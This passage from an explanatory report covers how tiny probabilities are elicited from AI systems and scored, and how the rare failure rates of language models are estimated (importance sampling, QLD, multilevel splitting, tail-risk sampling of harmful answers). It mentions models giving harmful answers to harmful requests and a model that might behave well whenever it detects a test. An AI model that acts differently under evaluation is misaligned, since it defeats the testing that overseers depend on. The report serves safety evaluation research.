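which is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and about 65%. A model could then do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of zero, which earns exactly nothing. A model that forecasts events has no such trick available, because it can't choose an easier event. This argument for the Brier score therefore doesn't apply to the official's question.

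*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that Chandak and colleagues rewarded forecasting models using the Brier score combined with accuracy for open-ended questions, while Turtel and colleagues used the log score for yes-or-no questions.

Ye and colleagues trained their agent, AlphaBet, mainly with the Brier score. AlphaBet searches dated news articles and forecasts the same event on several dates before the outcome is known. Training on 1,028 Polymarket events lowered its Brier score on new questions from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 to 2. Chandak and colleagues' method, applied to the same underlying model, scored 0.765. Most of AlphaBet's gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and a smaller part came from finding better evidence.

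The market crowd typically gave the actual outcome about twice as much probability as the untrained model did, and about 1.5 times as much as AlphaBet did. So training on the Brier score can improve the log score too, at least on questions with ordinary probabilities. But with only 1,028 training events, the model could hardly have learned to tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

Near zero, the fault that Ye and colleagues found in dividing score differences by their spread within a group of forecasts could be especially harmful. By their formula, training then aims for a forecast in which each outcome's probability has been divided by the spread of scores under that outcome. For a yes-or-no question where the group's forecasts lie close to $q$, the spread if the event doesn't happen is $q/(1-q)$ times the spread if it does. This is true of every smooth proper rule, and it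 means that training aims for odds of

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If the true chance is 1% and the model already reports 1%, the training pushes it towards 1 in 10,000. Once it reports 1 in 10,000, the training pushes it towards about 1 in a million. For any true chance below 50%, the forecast keeps falling towards zero until it is so low that a small constant in the formula stops the fall. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme. Omitting it has no drawback, and several recent forecasting projects have left it out. Anyone who wants tiny probabilities from a model would benefit from knowing whether its developers did too.

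### Does it help to tell a model the scoring rule?

People who learn the scoring rule may change their forecasts to earn more. For a language model, a scoring rule in the prompt is only more text, unless the model was trained to respond to such descriptions.

Schoenegger and colleagues tested 38 prompts, including one about the scoring rule. With that prompt, the average Brier score was 0.006 worse than with the plain prompt, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the average forecast stayed at 45%. Offering a tip or describing high personal stakes didn't help either. Asking for the historical frequency of similar events seemed to help slightly, but the result wasn't statistically significant. Only two prompts clearly changed accuracy, and both made it worse. One asked for Bayesian reasoning, and the other asked the model to propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select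 one.

These models are two years old, and the experiment couldn't have detected an effect on tiny probabilities because it used the Brier score. Nobody seems to have repeated the human experiments on percentages and "1 in X" with language models, so an official who uses a language model should try both formats.

### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

If a model gives a risk as 1 in 1,000,000 but recommends expensive precautions against it, the official has reason to doubt the number. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six small models for this kind of mismatch. They first asked each model for a probability, such as the chance that a student with certain grades drops out. In a new conversation, they gave it the same facts, told it how bad each mistake would be, and asked for a probability and a decision.

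In one example, supporting a student who doesn't need it costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is above 9.1%. The small models often chose an action that didn't follow from the probability they had just given. They also changed their probabilities when shown the costs, although the facts about the student were the same. Further training on worked examples reduced both problems. Yamin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the leading models were fairly but not perfectly consistent.

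The decision thresholds ran from 9.1% to 90.9%, so the results don't show whether a model that states 1 in 1,000,000 would act on that estimate. The change in probabilities may also be a problem for questions about extinction, because researchers can leave out the stakes when they ask about a student but not when they ask for the chance of human extinction.

### Models in place of expert panels

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to simulate them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a human panel and a panel of simulated experts to estimate how much AI adds to particular risks.

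In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had one model play all five experts in a Delphi panel, each with a different persona. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates, read a summary of everyone's reasoning and then revise. Lorenz and Fritz checked the model's accuracy by asking for quantities with known answers, such as how often a given AI agent succeeds at a set of hacking tasks.

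Estimates from the two leading models tested had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates and were off by about five percentage points on average. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation turned negative on two of the three tests. The models evidently relied on prior information about the agents, and nobody has comparable information about a catastrophe that has never happened.

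An average error of five percentage points is good when success rates run from a few per cent to 90%, but it doesn't show how well a model estimates a probability of 1 in 10,000. The simulated panels agreed with human panels on most questions, but the largest differences were on long-range projections and open-ended counts, which are closest to what the official wants to know.

Five personas of one model make correlated errors, so averaging them helps less than averaging five independent experts. If the correlation is 0.9, the average's typical error is only 4% smaller than one persona's. Adding different models helps only if they contribute new information. In Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of the ten best bots.

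Kauk's survey shows that an estimate of AI risk can depend considerably on which model is asked. The typical model's stated risk rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. More expensive models tend to be more capable, so they may give higher estimates because they understand the danger better or because they have absorbed more of what people have written about it. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates. Almost half the variation in single answers came from differences between repeated answers by the same model, and averaging five answers removed most of that noise.

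The models' median answer of 10% was twice the median in the survey from which Kauk took the question, so they weren't simply repeating that figure. But they may have been repeating the survey's median for another version of the question, which was also 10%, or choosing a round number. Kauk suggests training models without any published estimates to see whether their answers change. Until someone does that, the official shouldn't count a model's 10% as another opinion alongside those of the human experts.

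## How are the chances of a model's own rare failures estimated and scored?

Researchers estimate the chance of a model's rare failure either by making the failure more common in their samples and correcting for the change, or by extrapolating from the model's normal behavior. They can then score the estimates against a measured probability, without waiting for a disaster. On the main benchmark, which method scores best depends on the scoring rule.

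Tiny probabilities matter here because popular models answer so many queries. If a model fails with a chance of 10⁻⁹ per query, the chance of at least one failure in a billion independent queries is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^9}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%.$$

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If each message had a 1 in a billion chance of producing a particular failure, the chance of at least one such failure on a given day would be 92%. A safety test with 10,000 queries would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing it.

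### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, named the problem low-probability estimation. Given a model and a method for generating random inputs, the task is to estimate the chance that a random input leads to a particular unwanted output, when that chance is too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

The experiment used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Given an input, each model computes a number, called a logit, for each of 48,262 possible tokens. The output is always the token with the highest logit, so only the input is random.

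The inputs came from eight distributions. One produces strings of hexadecimal code, another produces English words at their usual frequencies, and a third produces random capital letters after "He screamed" or "She screamed". All eight draw each token independently, so the English inputs are gibberish.

To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each recipe. They picked up to 256 target tokens per recipe with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The tokens are harmless stand-ins for a dangerous output. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,536 times per target. With that many random inputs, a token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ has a 48% chance of appearing at least once, and one with a probability of 10⁻⁹ has a chance of about 1 in 15,000.

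Even the reference values are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so Parulekar and Liu put the typical error at 48%. At 10⁻⁷, it is about 5%.

### Making the rare output common

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the model produce the target output more often. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ under the original distribution and $r(x)$ its probability under the new one. Each drawn input that leads to the target output counts as $p(x)/r(x)$ instead of 1. The estimate is the average over all draws.

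Suppose only one input triggers the output, and the original recipe generates it once in a billion draws. If the new recipe generates it once in a hundred, it should appear about ten times in 1,000 draws. Each appearance counts as 10⁻⁹/10⁻², or 10⁻⁷, so the average over all 1,000 draws is 10 × 10⁻⁷/1,000 = 10⁻⁹, which matches the true probability.

Finding a good new recipe is difficult. Wu and Hilton tried two approaches:

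- **Token by token.** The method calculates roughly how much each token at each position raises the target's logit, makes the helpful tokens more common, and repeats. It can miss a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens match.
- **Random walk.** The method changes one token of an input at a time and favours changes that raise the target's logit, so it can find useful combinations.

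Both approaches return zero unless they find at least one input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton point out that finding one can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. For example, suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a 256-bit code. Nobody knows how to find an input that gives a particular hash, but treating the output as random gives a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

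### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

Wu and Hilton also developed a method that doesn't need a triggering input, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD). It uses the model's activations, here the 512 numbers from which the model computes its logits:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the activations.
2. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated.
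3. Find the smallest change from the average activation that would make the target token win, and note its direction.
4. Split each activation into a component along that direction and a remainder.
5. Combine every component with every remainder, which gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that produce the target.

Suppose the target appears only when both the component and the remainder are unusual enough, and each is that unusual in about one of every 10,000 runs. The sample will contain about 6.6 such components and 6.6 such remainders, which make about 43 combinations that produce the target. Dividing 43 by the 4.3 billion possible combinations gives an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸, even though the target probably never appeared in the real runs.

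This calculation assumes the component and the remainder are independent, but step 2 only makes them uncorrelated. If an unusual component rarely occurs together with an unusual remainder, the artificial activations will include too many successes. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton found that extra samples improved QLD only up to a point, which suggests the independence assumption was the main problem.

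### How should the estimates be scored?

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss because it is proper and depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability. Under squared error, the most common tokens would have dominated the average.

Importance sampling often gives an estimate of exactly zero, and a single zero makes a method's average loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate $q$ with $aq^c+b$ before scoring it, where $b$ raises the zeros to a small positive number. They chose the three constants separately for each method and recipe to minimise the loss, leaving out each token in turn to avoid overfitting.

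These are the average losses after the adjustment:

| Model | Best constant guess | QLD | Token by token | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best but was still far from accurate. A method that overestimated every probability by a factor of 11, or underestimated every one by a factor of 3.8, would get a loss of 1.48.

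The adjustment also makes some methods look more accurate than they are. If a method's estimates were always exactly ten times too high, setting $a$ to 0.1 would give it a perfect score. Someone estimating a real failure rate couldn't make this correction, because choosing the constants requires the true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu score the unadjusted estimates instead, using the weight $(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$ to keep the loss finite. If the true probability is $p$, an estimate of zero has a loss of $p/\varepsilon-\ln(1+p/\varepsilon)$ at $\alpha=2$. With their $\varepsilon$ of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, the loss is about 3,000 when $p$ is 10⁻⁹ and about 30 million when $p$ is 10⁻⁵. The penalty for estimating zero therefore depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$. When they varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude, the losses of the importance-sampling methods changed a lot, but the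 comparison between the two leading methods was largely stable.

They also reweight the losses so that common tokens don't dominate. When an estimate is off by a given factor, the loss is roughly proportional to $p^{2-\alpha}$, so at $\alpha=1.5$ a token with probability 10⁻⁵ would count 100 times as much as one with probability 10⁻⁹. Multiplying each loss by $p^{\alpha-2-\gamma}$ corrects this. When $\gamma=0$, tokens of every rarity count about equally, and when $\gamma=1$, a token ten times rarer counts ten times as much.

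Parulekar and Liu note that the true probability is still the best estimate, because the extra weight depends only on the truth, but this holds only for someone who knows the truth. Without the extra weight, the expert who gives equal weight to 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000 should report the mean, about 1 in 200. With $\alpha=1.5$ and $\gamma=0$, an error counts 100 times as much if the lower probability is true, and the best report drops to 1 in 10,000. At $\alpha=2$ and $\gamma=0$, the extra weight is 1, so the mean is best again. The reweighting is reasonable for comparing finished algorithms, but an official shouldn't use it to pay experts.

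### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu's own estimator uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. An expert who splits a catastrophe into steps has to guess each probability, whereas the algorithm measures them:

1. Start with 2,000 activations from random inputs. For each one, calculate how far the target's logit is above or below the highest other logit.
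2. Set a threshold that about 40% of the activations pass, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold.
5. Repeat with higher thresholds until the target token wins, then multiply the survival rates together.

If 40% survive each round, it takes about 23 rounds to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹.

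The random steps rely on a model of which activations are typical, and errors in that model carry over to the estimate. Parulekar and Liu use a distribution with heavy tails so that extreme activations are not too rare. They tested this choice on 12 tokens from the hexadecimal recipe, the hardest case. Only one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low with the heavy-tailed distribution, compared with 11 with a normal distribution. The algorithm may also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

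### The ranking reverses

Parulekar and Liu compared the methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. These are the average losses for the two leading methods, with $\gamma=0$:

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

At $\alpha=1.5$, which penalises over- and underestimates about equally, splitting has a lower loss than QLD on two models and roughly the same loss on the third. At $\alpha=2$, which penalises underestimates more, QLD's loss is 5 to 85 times lower than splitting's.

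Splitting's estimates are centred closer to the truth than QLD's but are more scattered, and a few are far too low. Ignoring the small effect of $\varepsilon$, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction has a loss of 59 at $\alpha=1.5$. At $\alpha=2$, the loss is 992 if the estimate is too low and 5.9 if it is too high. A few severe underestimates can then outweigh hundreds of good estimates, which favours QLD because its estimates tend to be high.

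The reversal doesn't depend on the new loss. Squared error between log probabilities, which is symmetric but not proper, favours splitting on all three models, while the Itakura–Saito loss favours QLD.

Importance sampling, which did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, ranks last at both values of $\alpha$. The scoring now penalizes its many zeros, and Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had worsened QLD's results. So each of the three approaches looks best under one of the three scoring methods.

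Splitting's lead at $\alpha=1.5$ was also no longer consistent when Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the least reliable reference values. Splitting did better on rare tokens, while QLD did better on the most common ones in the two larger models.

Anyone choosing between these methods should therefore decide which errors matter before looking at the results. An auditor who is mainly afraid of missing a danger might choose QLD. A developer with a long list of possible failures to investigate might prefer splitting, if they can spare 300 to 400 times as much computing time per estimate. Dividing QLD's estimates by its usual overestimate wouldn't work well. The overestimate grows as events get rarer, so a correction based on events common enough to measure would be too small for the rarest ones.

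### Estimating without samples

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a mathematical description of the input distribution and calculate how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. The description includes averages, correlations and some higher-order statistics that capture departures from a normal distribution.

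In one test, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. Its typical error stayed below 30% for probabilities down to about 1 in 570,000. With the same amount of computation, ordinary sampling does worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695, because a single occurrence of the rare event in the sample produces a large overestimate.

These were simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, so the result may not hold for trained language models. If it did, developers could train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a failure that nobody had seen. Training on examples from importance sampling can't do this, because someone first has to find the failure.

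### Whole answers instead of single tokens

Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a harmful answer the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 313 harmful requests. When two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, always chose the most likely token, each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

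Angell and colleagues estimate the probabilities of a model's rare failures by importance sampling, using a modified, less safe version of the model to generate the answers. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling.

In their results, the chance of failure also depends heavily on the exact wording. For one request, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 7 million. Another AI model then reworded the request in 25 ways without trying to get around the safeguards, and the worst version had a chance of about 1 in 700. The failure probability for a single prompt is therefore a poor predictor of how often the model will fail when millions of people ask in their own words.

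Another AI model judges which answers are harmful, and its mistakes matter more as failures get rarer. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, even a perfectly safe model will seem to fail about once in 10,000 answers.

Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. At several points during generation, their method copies partial answers from groups that seem likely to lead to the rare output and drops some from crowded groups. It then adjusts the answers' weights so the estimate stays correct on average. For example, one partial answer with a weight of 1 in 1,000 might become ten copies, each with a weight of 1 in 10,000.

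They tested the method on a tiny model that sometimes writes toxic stories. On one prompt, the reference probability was about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, and the better versions' estimates, averaged over 40 runs, came within a few per cent of it. But the reference value was based on only about 13 toxic stories, so it could easily be wrong by a quarter. Estimates from single runs varied by more than the probability itself, and the better versions were only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version that grouped the partial answers at random did worse than ordinary sampling.

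Researchers can reuse the method's samples if they later broaden the definition of a harmful answer. In one test of this, most versions of the method gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value. Two competing methods, whose samples targeted the original definition, gave estimates about 60% too low.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a general framework for this kind of work and describes the field as "still in its infancy".

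### From a small test to deployment

A developer also needs to know how likely the worst prompts are to produce harmful behaviour once millions of people use a model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict this from a much smaller test. They estimate the chance that each test prompt produces the behaviour, then extend the trend in the ten highest values to a larger number of prompts.

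They assume that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁶ chance of causing a failure and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. Small measurement errors grow as the forecast extends to more prompts. If the chance measured for 1,000 prompts had been half as large, the forecast for 100,000 would have been about 0.6%.

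Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using up to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among up to 90,000. In most tests, they measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful text, which takes less compute than judging whole answers. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a lognormal distribution to all the test results, was too low 72% of the time.

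The choice of curve mattered even more for predicting what fraction of prompts would exceed a given danger level. The lognormal forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2,000 or more, compared with about six or seven for the main method. Both methods used the same tests, so the difference came from their assumptions about the tail.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and their test prompts came from the same source as the later ones. Real users may write different prompts, especially if they are looking for weaknesses.

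### How far is this from a catastrophe?

An estimated failure probability applies only to a particular distribution of inputs. If no input becomes more than $K$ times as common after deployment, the failure probability can rise by at most a factor of $K$. For example, if $K$ is 1,000, a probability of 10⁻⁹ can rise to at most 10⁻⁶. But an attacker who knows one input that triggers the failure can send it every time, and the original estimate then doesn't limit how often the model fails.

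A model might also behave well whenever it detects a test. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every situation the model could face in deployment at least a small probability, then estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. The definition of catastrophic behaviour would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident. Nobody has yet shown that an estimator can make such an estimate for a large model.

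The event on the benchmark is also much simpler than a real disaster. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. The failures that matter probably involve many steps and interactions with people or other software. One could define some of them by asking a second model to judge the output, but that model's mistakes would also affect the estimate.

Even an accurate failure rate wouldn't answer the official's question, because the risk also depends on how likely each failure is to cause a catastrophe. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure chance of 10⁻⁹ per message means about 900 failures a year. If each failure had a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,100. At 1 in a billion, it would be about 1 in 1.1 million. Low-probability estimation can help estimate the number of failures, but the chance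 that a failure leads to catastrophe depends on the world outside the model.

### Do developers publish such numbers?

Developers publish many test results, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, but they rarely give a probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focus on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models described the risk of a catastrophic outcome as very low but not completely negligible, which can't be scored because it doesn't include a number.

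Published tests are too small to estimate the chances of rare failures. According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries. A model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 7.5 million failures a day at 2.5 billion similar messages a day.

Developers may have good reasons not to publish a single probability of catastrophe, since much of it would be guesswork. But they could publish estimated rates for specific failures, the inputs they used, and how well their method estimated known failure rates. The official could then at least check that part of the argument.
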